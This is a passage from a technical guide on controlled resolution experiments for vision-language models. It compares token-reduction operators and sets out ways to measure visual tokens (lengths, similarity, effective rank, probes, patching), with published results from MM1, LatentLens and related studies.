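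T-REN is an encoder for search and segmentation, not a complete vision-language model. On COCO photographs, it used 24.4 times fewer tokens than its patch-based backbone and improved text-to-image retrieval by 18.4%. Its segmentation score rose from 24.7 to 30.6 on ADE20K and from 36.9 to 52.7 on Cityscapes, but merging was switched off for these tests, so the gains don't show that a few merged tokens are enough for segmentation.

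A video test gives better evidence on the effect of merging. Merging within frames reduced the token count 29-fold, with a segmentation score of 38.6. Merging across frames as well raised the reduction to 254-fold, with a score of 38.3. The score probably fell so little because training pushed tokens from the same region to be nearly identical. When ToMe is added to an existing encoder, that encoder has not had this training.

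### How the merging rule changes the resolution effect

Khosla and colleagues also tried several grouping rules, including T-REN, in versions of their model with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. These results come from the end of the first training stage:

| How the model groups patches | Captioning | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| Colour segmentation, as in RVLM | 53.8 | 86.6 |
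| Features from a separate frozen encoder | 53.1 | 86.4 |
| Features from the encoder in training | 52.6 | 80.2 |
| T-REN with SigLIP 2 | 52.9 | 77.6 |

Captioning scores differ by 1.5 points and pointing scores by 9.0. The T-REN row also changes the encoder, so the grouping rule isn't the only possible cause. The two rows that group by features are closer to a direct comparison, and they still differ by 6.2 points on pointing.

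Suppose that a larger image scores 3 points higher on pointing than a smaller one when its tokens are merged in fixed windows. If the differences in the table carried over, the same image would gain 5.2 points with colour segmentation and lose 3.8 with T-REN. A resolution effect measured with merging therefore depends on the merging rule, and repeating the comparison with a second rule at the same token count shows by how much.

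Some merging rules also change during training. When the encoder that supplies the features is being trained, the groups can break into scattered pieces. With T-REN on another encoder, C-RADIOv4-H, about 37% of the region tokens in text-heavy images had become disconnected after 1,000 steps. Two models trained at 224 and 448 px could end up with different groupings even if they began with the same rule. Grouping by colour avoids this because it depends only on the pixels.

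But colour segmentation has its own resolution. At inference, RVLM segments a copy of the image whose longer side is at most 768 px. Increasing that limit from 384 to 1,024 px, with the same trained model, raised the InfographicVQA score from 71.0 to 75.2 and the average number of tokens on that benchmark from 1,053 to 1,669. If the segmentation size rises with the image size, some of the apparent benefit of sharper input may come from finer grouping and the extra tokens it creates.

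## Measuring what a control does to the tokens

Every reduction operator changes the tokens as well as their number, and benchmark scores don't show how. Before looking at any scores, an experimenter can find out by running both models on the same few hundred images, then saving and measuring the vectors t₁ to t_N that enter the language model for each image. This takes little compute. Training one condition twice with different random seeds also helps. Two seeds never give exactly the same tokens, so a difference between conditions can be attributed to the conditions only if it clearly exceeds the difference between seeds.

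### Token lengths

The length of token i, whose entries are t with subscripts i and d, is

$$\lVert t_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{d} t_{i,d}^2}$$

The median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of length are enough to show that average pooling shortens the token vectors. A map of the lengths over the image shows whether the busiest parts have the shortest tokens. If the connector ends with a normalisation layer, measuring before and after it shows how much of the difference remains.

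The lengths of token vectors are comparable only within one language model. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained connectors between three vision encoders and three language models. Visual tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine combinations, often 10 to 100 times longer. The entries of the longest tokens were roughly 100 times larger with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B than with OLMo-7B.

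A large enough change in the length of the token vectors harms a model. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, multiplied a trained model's visual tokens by 0.01. The early layers then altered the tokens much more, as they do with text, and visual understanding got worse. Pooling changes lengths by a factor of perhaps two, so its effect could be far smaller. To check, one can rescale the pooled tokens to the lengths of the unpooled ones and rerun the benchmark. If the score stays the same, length is not the explanation. A drop is harder to interpret, because the model never trained on the rescaled tokens.

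A feature's length is also a poor guide to how much image content it carries. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, Fan and colleagues found that the longest features were almost identical from one image to the next, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Removing the corresponding tokens changed the average benchmark score by no more than 0.1 points.

### Pairwise similarity

The mean pairwise cosine measures how alike the tokens of one image are:

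$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{t_i \cdot t_j}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert t_j\rVert} = \frac{N\lVert m\rVert^2 - 1}{N-1}$$

Here m is the mean of the tokens after scaling each to length 1. The right-hand side is faster to compute and shows that the measure depends only on how strongly the tokens share a common direction.

*A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 0.38 for visual tokens and 0.04 for text tokens. *Centering before Pruning* (Wen, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports nearly the same value, 0.37, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 photographs.

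The same mean cosine can come from very different arrangements of tokens. In Wen and colleagues' data, only 2.3% of pairs had a negative cosine and none fell below −0.5. After they subtracted each image's mean token, 32% of pairs fell below −0.5. In the original data, 5.3% of pairs were near-duplicates, with a cosine above 0.99. A single group of almost identical tokens could explain much of this, since a group with 23% of the tokens would supply 0.23² = 5.3% of the pairs. Fan and colleagues found a group of about that size in the same model, described below. A histogram of the cosines, before and after subtracting the mean token, would show such a group, but the average cosine does not.

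Grouping the token pairs by distance can help identify what a control did to the tokens. *Script* (2025) reports that similarity is highest between neighbouring tokens, falls with distance and then rises again at long range. If the control changes similarity only between neighbours, that points to blending within or across windows. A change at every distance suggests that the tokens have a new shared direction.

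Average pooling tends to raise the mean, and selecting dissimilar tokens lowers it. When Wen and colleagues kept 32 tokens chosen to be far apart, the mean fell from 0.37 to 0.26, while 32 random tokens left it at 0.37. The clustering method of Lee and colleagues falls somewhere between. It chooses cluster centres so that the cosine similarity between any two centres' encoder features stays within a threshold, then uses attention to combine each cluster's patches into one token. A threshold of 0.65 gave about 74 tokens per image, and a threshold of 0.3 gave about 14. But the threshold limits only the similarity of the centres, before the attention step and the projection, so the finished tokens could be more alike than the threshold allows the centres to be.

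### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the tokens use. Stack the tokens into an N × D matrix and compute its singular values σ, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its main directions. *Just MLPs* (2026) uses the formula

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, and values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9. Effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens, so two token-matched conditions have the same upper bound. Subtracting the mean token before computing it prevents the direction the tokens share from dominating the result.

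A sharp drop in effective rank would reveal a resampler whose queries all return roughly the same vector. A small loss of content is much harder to detect from effective rank. *LRCP* (2026) found that the main directions of the visual tokens hardly changed after tokens were randomly deleted, so the rank could stay the same even if every token for a word in the image were lost. Noise can also raise the rank without adding useful information.

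The measure doesn't transfer well between models. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) found clearly different dimensions for the visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. According to *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), the visual dimension stays low through Cambrian's early layers but starts rising sooner in EVE. A resolution study should compare effective rank only at the same layer of models that are identical except for the control.

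### Nearest-word readings

A more direct test is to check whether each visual token still resembles the same words after the control is applied. *LatentLens* (Krojer et al.) runs almost 3 million short image captions through the language model and stores the vectors the model produces for the words. It then finds the stored vectors most similar to each visual token. A token from the part of an image showing a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

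If A_k(i) and B_k(i) are the k nearest stored vectors for the token at place i in conditions A and B, the average overlap is

$$O_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|A_k(i) \cap B_k(i)\right|$$

Krojer and colleagues computed this for several changes to one model, with k = 5:

| Change to the training | Shared neighbours out of 5 | Change in readable tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 2.5 | +0.4 |
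| Linear connector instead of three layers | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Single-sentence captions | 1.8 | −2.5 |
| Language model also trained | 1.9 | +5.5 |
| Locating objects instead of captioning | 0.0 | −34.2 |

Changing the seed alone replaces half of the neighbours, so an overlap of 2.1 after a change of operator would be close to noise. A low overlap doesn't prove a loss, because two captions can describe the same thing in different words. The formula also requires tokens that correspond by position, which a resampler doesn't provide.

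The last column counts a token as readable if an AI judge, GPT-5, found that at least one of its five nearest words fitted the image. Across 15 models, 68% of visual tokens were readable, compared with 32% and 24% for older methods that use only the language model's input or output vocabulary. Using a linear or a three-layer connector made almost no difference, but both process each patch separately, so the result doesn't show what a reduction operator does.

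The ready-made models in the study offer only weak evidence on that. Two Molmo models, which pool 2 × 2 windows by attention, averaged 78% and 86%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, with no reduction, and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 2 × 2 merging, fell between 55% and 62%. A 2 × 2 reduction evidently doesn't prevent tokens from being readable, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect. Krojer and colleagues tested no resamplers and caution that these may behave differently.

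The share of readable tokens might also help detect an undertrained connector. In one training run, it rose from 12% at step 100 to 28% at step 1,000 and 75% at step 6,000, then levelled off. If the share in a 448 px condition is still far below that in its 224 px counterpart, the 448 px condition probably needs more training before their scores can be compared fairly.

### Tokens with little content and tokens with a lot

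Fan and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which a token on a labelled object passed only if its nearest words in the input vocabulary included the exact label. About 2% of these tokens passed at the input to the language model, and about 10% after the seventh layer. These results are compatible with the 68% that Krojer and colleagues reported, because their judge accepted any fitting word, including a colour, an associated idea or something elsewhere in the image.

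They also sorted LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens into three groups. "Sink" tokens are nearly the same in every image, and some attract a lot of attention. "Dead" tokens, about 30% of all visual tokens, are also nearly the same in every image but attract little attention. "Alive" tokens, about 60%, carry content specific to the image. Removing the dead tokens raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) has since used the same groups to analyse token pruning.

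Two conditions with equal token counts may therefore have different numbers of useful tokens. If 60% of 256 tokens are useful, for example, that is about 154. Token merging would combine many of the near-identical tokens and leave more of the 256 for image-specific content, which average pooling cannot do. Counting each condition's tokens that barely change from image to image would reveal such a difference.

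A single token can also hold several facts. Fan and colleagues rendered objects small enough to fit inside one patch and asked the model to name the object, its colour and how many there were. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of them it also got the colour and number right. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat one nearest word as a full description of a token.

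### Footprint size and variation

Granularity needs separate measures, because tokens with identical statistics could cover very different parts of the image. Let a with subscripts i and j be the weight of patch j in token i, scaled so that each token's weights sum to 1. With P patches in total, the share of the image that token i covers is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{P\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$$

For 2 × 2 pooling of a 448 px image, four weights of 1/4 give 4/1,024 = 1/256 of the image. An unpooled patch at 224 px also gives 1/256. A resampler query that weights every patch equally gives 1, the whole image. For space-to-depth, it makes sense to weight the stacked patches equally.

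F can't tell two neighbouring patches from two in opposite corners. The spread of the footprint can:

$$s_i^2 = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert p_j - \bar{p}_i\rVert^2$$

where p_j is the position of patch j and the barred p is the token's weighted mean position. To describe how unevenly an operator treats the image, divide the standard deviation of F by its mean. The result is 0 for any regular grid. For the beach photograph in the previous section, with 32 merged tokens of 25 patches each and 224 tokens of one patch, it is about 2.0.

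Many questions concern one object, so the number of tokens on that object is often more useful than an average over the image. For a region R,

$$n(R) = \sum_i \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij}$$

This gives 56 tokens for the people on the beach with a regular grid and 224 with merging. Rangapur and colleagues report a similar measure, tokens per table cell. Pages with up to 100 cells had a median of 63 tokens per cell and an average table score of 0.96, while pages with more than 1,000 cells had 1.1 and scored 0.59. The type also shrank from 20 px to 8 px, and the longest tables nearly filled the output limit, so too few tokens per cell is only one possible cause of the lower score.

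### Rebuilding an outline from whole tokens

The last granularity measure asks how closely a set of whole tokens can match an object's shape. If U_S is the combined footprint of the tokens in a set S, the score is

$$J(R) = \max_S \frac{|U_S \cap R|}{|U_S \cup R|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. When footprints don't overlap, you can easily find the best set by sorting the tokens by the share of their footprint that lies inside the object, adding them one by one, and keeping the set with the highest score.

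A 56 px square logo in a 448 px image with 28 × 28 px tokens matches four tokens exactly if it lines up with the grid. Shifting it 14 px right and 14 px down lowers the best score to 0.5. The logo scores the same in a 224 px image with unpooled patches, because each patch covers the same share of the scene. Merging can score higher if the merged regions follow the logo's edges, or lower if they combine the logo with its background.

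None of these measures accounts for mixing inside the encoder, so a token may also describe things outside its footprint.

### Probes for position and characters

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a known property from a token. For position, it estimates the coordinates of the footprint's centre, and for text it gives a probability for each character:

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = Wt + b, \qquad \hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W't + b')$$

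Both conditions need the same number of training examples, and the test images must not appear in the training set. A position probe detects operators that remove location from the tokens. A poor result may not matter much for a grid operator, because the language model can also get location from each token's place in the sequence. A resampler's token order doesn't indicate location, so the tokens themselves have to contain it.

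Rangapur and colleagues used character probes on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to trace where small text gets lost. Probe accuracy after the vision encoder was 0.82 for pages with 3,796 tokens, 0.40 with 1,024, 0.22 with 400 and 0.11 with 144. Guessing gives about 0.09. The pages aren't token-matched, so image size shrinks along with token count, and going from 3,796 to 1,024 tokens cuts the height of the letters almost in half.

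The probes before and after the projector come closer to testing an operator, because the page stays the same while the projector joins each 2 × 2 group of patches. Probe accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for digits and from 0.56 to 0.41 for letters. It fell by at most 0.02 for column boundaries, merged cells and the gaps between columns. The projector seems to weaken fine content and leave coarse structure nearly intact.

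Some of the drop might occur because the probe's task is harder after the projector. At 150 dots per inch, one token covers three or four characters of 10-point text, so a probe has to identify one of several characters encoded in the same vector. A patch before the projector covers only a quarter of that area. Training a separate probe for each quarter of the token would make the comparison fairer.

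### Readable, present and used

Low probe accuracy is weaker evidence of information loss than it seems, because the information may still be present in a form the probe can't read. For example, a connector could transform its features by a reversible but complicated function. This would lose no information, but a linear probe might fail completely.

High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the language model can use the information. When Rangapur and colleagues retrained only the projector of the base model, probe accuracy rose by 0.08 but the score on olmOCR-bench fell from 71.0 to 48.0. Presumably, the probe could decode the new vectors more easily, but the language model hadn't been trained on them.

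Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the image tokens. It copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Rangapur and colleagues ran the model on degraded pages and replaced the image tokens with those from the clean pages. Doing this at the input of the language model restored all of the lost quality. That result is nearly guaranteed, because if the image reaches the language model only through these tokens, the patched run is identical to the clean one. The result at layer 16 is more informative. The same replacement there restored only 50% of the lost quality (95% interval 39–63%), so about half of the damage had already passed from the image positions to the text by that layer.

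### Attention maps and readings without a fixed place

Attention maps, nearest-word readings and patches of single tokens all assume that a token belongs to some part of the image. How well this holds depends on the operator:

| Operator | Where a token belongs | Attention map | Patching one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, space-to-depth, attention pooling in windows | The same block in every image | Direct | Restores that block |
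| Token merging or clustering | The patches that formed it, which vary by image | Needs the list of patches | Needs the same grouping in both runs |
| Resampler | A weighted mixture of the whole grid | Needs the resampler's own attention too | Restores a query's output, not a place |

Even where a map is possible, the operator affects how it looks. Lee and colleagues assign the attention on each cluster token to all the patches in that cluster. They describe the resulting maps as more focused than those of an ordinary connector. But the clusters tend to follow objects, so even random attention would produce object-shaped regions. Assigning random weights to the same clusters would show how much of the improvement comes from this way of drawing the maps.

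For a resampler, one can multiply the language model's attention by the resampler's attention, much as *DeCo* did with its relevance maps. However, the result depends on which attention heads one averages.

Nearest-word readings have a related problem in that percentages from models with different token counts aren't strictly comparable. The judge in *LatentLens* compares the words with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, which covers 3.5% of the image with 256 tokens and 1.6% with 576. A larger box is more likely to contain something that fits the words. In a matched pair with grid operators, the boxes are the same size relative to the scene. With a resampler, it isn't obvious what box to draw for each token.

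### Repairing a degraded image token by token

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, show that patching is useful and that it depends on footprints. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly from a clean image but wrongly from a copy degraded by changes such as blur, noise or downsampling. They then restored the clean version of selected tokens, starting with those expected to favour the clean-image answer most, and counted how many were needed to recover half of the answers that restoring every token recovered.

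The image shares below use the median token counts for the two Qwen models:

| Model | Patches per token | Restored in the encoder | Restored after the connector | Share of image, encoder | Share of image, after connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 | 13.4 | 3.5 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 8.1% | 7.7% |

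InternVL3.5's connector cuts the number of tokens holding the answer to a quarter, but each token after the connector covers four patches, so the restored area hardly changes. The same is true of both Qwen models. Token counts alone can therefore make a connector appear to concentrate the answer, so comparisons of interpretability results between operators should report footprints as well as token counts.

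The experiment also confirms that long tokens aren't necessarily informative. After LLaVA-1.5's connector, restoring the longest tokens first took 252 tokens to reach the halfway point, while restoring tokens in random order took about 127.

Restoring the image tokens eventually stops helping at deeper layers of the language model. On MMBench, the share of recovered answers fell below half of its starting level at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 17 of 36 in InternVL3.5. In the first section's comparison, heads for locating objects also sat deeper in InternVL3.5 than in LLaVA-1.5, but InternVL3.5 had up to three times as many tokens. Here InternVL3.5 had 256 tokens and LLaVA-1.5 had 576, yet the image still mattered until a later layer in InternVL3.5. The two studies measure different things, but a longer sequence now looks like an unlikely explanation for the difference in depth.

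Bhutani and colleagues also trained probes on five of the models. In all five, the probes could still decode the image tokens at layers where restoring those tokens no longer changed the answers, so probe results alone would suggest that the tokens still mattered there.

The method needs clean and degraded token arrays of the same shape, which a token-matched control provides. But blur can change which parts of the image merged and resampled tokens cover, and the software will then swap mismatched tokens without raising an error. For merging, using the clean image's grouping for both copies prevents this. With a resampler, an experimenter can still restore all the tokens at once to find the layer where this stops repairing the answer. Restoring a few can show which queries matter, but not which part of the image the answer depended on. None of the seven models in the study has a resampler,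 so the study's finding that a few small regions are enough applies only to tokens with a fixed place in the image.

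## Combining several controls in one experiment

A resolution study can use an upsampled control and a reduction operator together, because each covers a gap in the other. Combining them takes five conditions (the letters are new and don't match the table in the first section):

| Condition | Source detail | Encoder grid | Reduction | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 224 px | 16 × 16 | none | 256 |
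| B | 448 px | 32 × 32 | none | 1,024 |
| C | 448 px | 32 × 32 | chosen operator | 256 |
| D | 224 px, enlarged | 32 × 32 | none | 1,024 |
| E | 224 px, enlarged | 32 × 32 | same operator as C | 256 |

B, C, D and E cover every combination of sharp or blurred images with a full or reduced sequence, all on the same encoder grid. A is the ordinary low-resolution model.

Most of the experiments described so far fill in only part of this table. PaliGemma includes A, B and D, while VILA, MobileVLM and Gemma 3 include versions of A and C. Zhao and colleagues come closest to C and E by comparing sharp and blurred images in InternVL3.5 with a limit of one tile.

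### What each contrast measures

Let each letter also stand for the benchmark score in that condition. The plain token-matched gain is C − A, and condition E splits it in two:

$$C - A = (C - E) + (E - A)$$

C − E measures the effect of detail with the token count, encoder grid and operator fixed. E − A measures the combined effect of the larger grid and the operator without new detail, including the effects of the extra encoder compute and any layers the operator adds. B − D also measures the effect of detail, but with all 1,024 tokens and no operator.

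The difference between the two estimates of detail shows whether the reduction gets in the way:

$$(B - D) - (C - E) = (B - C) - (D - E)$$

The performance gain from image detail with the full sequence, minus the gain with 256 tokens, equals the performance drop from the token reduction on sharp images, minus the drop on blurred ones. If this difference is large and positive, much of the useful detail is lost in the reduction to 256 tokens, either because of the reduction operator or because 256 tokens are too few.

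All the scores in the next table are invented.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | C − A | C − E | E − A | B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 49 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| Operator effect | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 55 | +5 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Lost detail | 50 | 60 | 49 | 55 | 49 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +5 |

In the top row, detail adds 6 points with 256 tokens, while the larger grid and operator together lower the score by 1, so the plain matched gain of 5 slightly understates the effect of detail. The naive gain, B − A, is 10 points, with 5 from detail and 5 from the larger grid and its longer sequence.

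The middle row has the same matched gain of 5 points, but none of it comes from detail, since the blurred images score just as well as the sharp ones. B and D also score no higher than A, so the most likely source is the extra layers in the operator, though the larger grid could still have helped if the longer sequence cancelled its benefit in B and D. Someone who ran only A and C couldn't tell this row from the one above it.

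The bottom row shows what a barely trained resampler might produce. Detail adds 5 points with the full sequence, but C − A and C − E both make it appear useless. This is the main reason to include B and D, even though they take the most compute to train.

### Adding a second operator

Repeating C and E with a second reduction operator adds only two conditions, because A, B and D don't reduce tokens. The second operator should have different weaknesses from the first. Average pooling and space-to-depth make a good pair, because pooling loses the arrangement inside each window, while the main risk with space-to-depth is an undertrained projection. Average pooling and the C-Abstractor are a less useful pair, because both average neighbouring features, so they could lose the same detail and give similar results for that reason.

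If C − E is 6 points with one operator and 5.5 with the other, the effect of detail is unlikely to be an artefact of either operator. E − A may still differ between them because it includes the effect of the operator itself. If C − E is near zero with both operators, the result is harder to interpret. The benchmark probably doesn't need the detail if B − D is also near zero, but if B − D is large, 256 tokens may be too few for any operator.

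Estimates of 6 and 2 points would still support a benefit from detail, but they would not justify giving a single figure for its size. The experimenter should report both estimates and check whether longer training narrows the gap between them.

If one operator gives +3 and the other −2, and the difference is larger than the noise, the experiment doesn't support a general claim about detail at this token count. A negative C − E means sharper images made the model worse. This could happen with merging if sharp background texture took up tokens that went to the main object in the blurred version.

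Published results show that the sign can depend on the operator. Liao and colleagues compared shrunken images with compressed large ones, which is a version of C − A. At a 99% token reduction, the shrunken images scored 13.2 on OCRBench. Large images compressed with DART, which removes near-duplicate tokens, scored 23.2, but those compressed with the three other methods scored between 3.5 and 5.8. The benefit of the large images was therefore +10 points with DART and about −7 to −10 with the other methods.

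### MM1's comparison of connectors

Apple's *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) includes a larger comparison of operators. It tests average pooling, attention pooling (a resampler) and convolutional mapping (the C-Abstractor from *Honeybee*), at 64 and 144 tokens and with 224 and 336 px images. It concludes that resolution and token count matter most and that the type of connector has little effect.

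*Supplementary Material for MM1*, by McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, reports the scores after fine-tuning. Each score is an average over many benchmarks, scaled so that attention pooling at the lowest setting scores 100.

| Connector | 224 px, 64 tokens | 336 px, 64 tokens | 336 px, 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 101.3 | 105.1 | 105.2 |
| Attention pooling | 100 | 103.2 | 106.2 |
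| C-Abstractor | 100.4 | 105.5 | 107.8 |

At 64 tokens, the larger image scores higher than the smaller one by 3.8 points with average pooling, 3.2 with attention pooling and 5.1 with the C-Abstractor. These gains differ by less than 2 points. With 14 px patches, average pooling needs 3 × 3 windows for the larger image and 2 × 2 for the smaller one, but the larger image still scores higher.

The value of extra tokens depends on the connector. Going from 64 to 144 tokens at 336 px adds 3.0 points with attention pooling and 2.3 with the C-Abstractor, but only 0.1 with average pooling. Someone who tested only average pooling would have concluded that 64 tokens were enough.

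At 336 px and 144 tokens, the three connectors differ by 2.6 points. This is small when choosing a connector for a large model, but it is more than half of the 3 to 5 point resolution effect found with any of the connectors.

The encoder ablation in the same paper is also a token-matched comparison, because its base configuration always passes on 144 tokens. With the same type of encoder, ViT-L, and a 2.9-billion-parameter language model, increasing the resolution from 224 to 336 px raised the average score from 36.9 to 39.9 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 62.2 to 66.0 with eight. Neither ablation includes a control with upsampled images, so these gains include the effects of both the larger grid and the added detail.

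### Results by task type

In *To Preserve or To Compress*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that averages like MM1's hide differences between tasks. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe and sorted the questions from three benchmarks into coarse perception (the scene or style of an image), fine perception (objects, their positions and text) and reasoning. Each cell below gives the scores at 224, 336 and 448 px.

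| Connector | Token count | Coarse | Fine | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 256, 576, 1,024 | 72.9, 75.4, 75.6 | 53.8, 66.4, 66.1 | 57.5, 59.8, 60.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 70.1, 74.5, 74.3 | 53.5, 59.4, 64.8 | 57.6, 58.6, 60.5 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 59.3, 68.0, 69.6 | 42.7, 54.1, 52.8 | 52.0, 57.3, 57.0 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 64.9, 74.1, 73.1 | 49.3, 63.1, 62.6 | 55.1, 59.4, 60.3 |

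At 336 px, the three compressing connectors differ by 9.0 points on fine perception but only 2.1 on reasoning. The choice of connector therefore matters more for fine perception, which is usually what researchers care about in a resolution study.

Lin and colleagues conclude that raising resolution above 336 px brings only marginal gains, which they attribute to diminishing returns and too little training data. But the figures they give in the text for compressing connectors match the C-Abstractor's results almost exactly. Average pooling gained 5.5 points on fine perception between 336 and 448 px, while the C-Abstractor lost 0.5 and the Q-Former lost 1.3. The 448 px models also used an encoder trained at 336 px with interpolated position codes, which may have lowered their scores.

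The study includes A, B and a version of C with 144 tokens instead of 256. The next table gives the gain from a 448 px image over two baselines at 224 px.

| Operator at 448 px | Fine, over A | Fine, over same operator | TextVQA, over A | TextVQA, over same operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | +11.0 | +11.4 | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Q-Former | −1.0 | +10.1 | −4.3 | +11.3 |
| C-Abstractor | +8.8 | +13.3 | +2.8 | +8.3 |

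Measured against A, doubling the resolution appears to help fine perception a lot with average pooling and hurt it slightly with the Q-Former. Using the same operator at both resolutions makes all the effects positive and matches the token counts exactly, but it isn't a good solution. The Q-Former's gains are large mainly because it did so badly at 224 px. Its GQA score rose from 28.4 at 224 px to 53.3 at 336 px, and finer detail can't plausibly account for a 25-point gain on questions about everyday scenes.

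The 224 px models may have had a more general problem than a lack of image detail. With the two-layer network, going from 224 to 336 px raised GQA by 9.4 points and ScienceQA by 6.2, while MobileVLM's plain connector gained only 1.1 points on GQA from the same step. Condition D would have helped test this. If the 448 px model had scored far above A on ScienceQA even with blurred images, the 224 px model itself would be weak, regardless of image detail.

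### Why both results can hold

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is the amount of training. MM1's pre-training data includes 2 billion image-text pairs, while Lin and colleagues used 1.23 million examples in total. In their experiments, the Q-Former's loss fell more slowly than the other connectors', and they warn that their conclusions might not apply with much more data. They note that InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former, was trained on 130 million examples.

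The choice of scores also affects which differences between connectors are visible. Three of the eight benchmarks in MM1's pre-training ablations test captioning, and McKinzie and colleagues reported averages, in which a connector that is poor at locating objects but good at captioning could look ordinary. In Lin and colleagues' study, even the Q-Former scored about the same as the others on ScienceQA at 336 px (70.9, against 70.2 for average pooling and 71.4 for the C-Abstractor), but it trailed by about 7 points on TextVQA.

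More data doesn't close the gap steadily, though. Fang and colleagues compared a resampler with space-to-depth at equal token counts:

| Reduction | Training samples | Resampler | Space-to-depth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 million | 65.5 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 8 million | 64.8 | 71.7 | 6.9 |
| 16-fold | 4 million | 65.9 | 66.6 | 0.8 |
| 16-fold | 8 million | 67.7 | 68.8 | 1.2 |
| 16-fold | 16 million | 70.4 | 70.8 | 0.4 |

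With a 4-fold reduction, doubling the data almost doubled the gap between space-to-depth and the resampler. With a 16-fold reduction, the gap was much smaller at every amount of data. At 8 million samples, cutting the tokens to a quarter lowered the space-to-depth score by 2.9 points and raised the resampler's by 2.9, so whether more tokens help depends on the operator. A resampler with more queries has to learn more distinct tokens, which may take far more than 8 million samples. MM1's scale could be enough, but nobody has trained the same connectors across the range of data amounts between the two studies.

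### Retraining or swapping operators

An experimenter can train a separate model for each condition, or train one 448 px model and change the images and operator at test time. Training separately shows how well a model can do under each condition, while results from test-time changes also reflect the model's unfamiliarity with blurred images and reduced tokens.

The training times reported by Lin and colleagues give a rough estimate of how long retraining would take. On eight A800 GPUs, a model with the two-layer network took 13.3 hours at 224 px and 23.0 at 448 px. A 448 px model with the C-Abstractor and 144 tokens took 9.4 hours. At those rates, the five conditions need about 78 hours, a second operator brings the total to 97, and running everything three times takes 12 days. Using 256 tokens would add a little more. This is practical for a small model, and swapping can still serve as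 a quick pilot, since one 448 px model supplies B, C, D and E.

A compromise is to fine-tune B, C, D and E from the same 448 px checkpoint for the same number of steps. This takes less compute than full retraining and removes some of the unfamiliarity. The amount of fine-tuning needed depends on the operator, and plotting C − E during the run shows whether the difference has settled.

Some operators also need changes elsewhere in the model. When Khosla and colleagues replaced patch tokens with region tokens and changed nothing else, the score on a pointing benchmark fell from 84.4 to 10.0. After they adapted the pooling, position encoding and decoders to irregular regions, it rose to 86.6. The initial drop therefore came from the missing adaptations, and stopping there would have made region tokens look much worse than patches.

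### Equal tuning and repeated runs

Identical training settings can suit some conditions better than others. Lin and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's learning rate and batch size for every connector, but those settings were chosen for a two-layer network, and a Q-Former might need different ones. A fairer comparison would try the same values in each condition, for example three learning rates for the connector, and select the best for each using data outside the benchmarks. The search should cover E as well as C, because the best rate for sharp images may not be the best for blurred ones.

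Repeated runs matter because the contrasts are small. If each condition has n runs and the scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the standard error of a contrast that involves m conditions is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

PaliGemma's variation was below 0.5 points on most tasks. With s = 0.5 and three runs per condition, the 95% interval is about ±1.1 points for C − E and about ±1.3 points for (B − D) − (C − E), which involves four conditions. In the first invented case, the 6-point effect of detail would be clear, but the −1-point effect of the grid and operator could easily be zero.

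The order of the training data is one source of this variation. McKinzie and colleagues found in early experiments that changing the random seed for the data could noticeably change the resulting model, so they trained nearly all their later models on the same examples in the same order. For a five-condition study, it's better to use several orders and run every condition with each. Subtracting scores within an order cancels any effect that order has on all the conditions equally, and the spread of these differences across orders shows whether the result depends on a particular order.

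Small differences between operators can also reverse with more data. Fang and colleagues tested a version of attention pooling that uses one query vector per 2 × 2 window. With 8 million samples, using the top-left feature as the query scored 0.6 points higher than using the mean, but with 16 million the mean scored higher. Later work can base design choices on such weak evidence. *MolmoAct* (2025), which describes a robot-control model, cites Molmo's 0.8-point lead for attention pooling over concatenation as the reason to prefer it.

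### Reporting text and whole scenes separately

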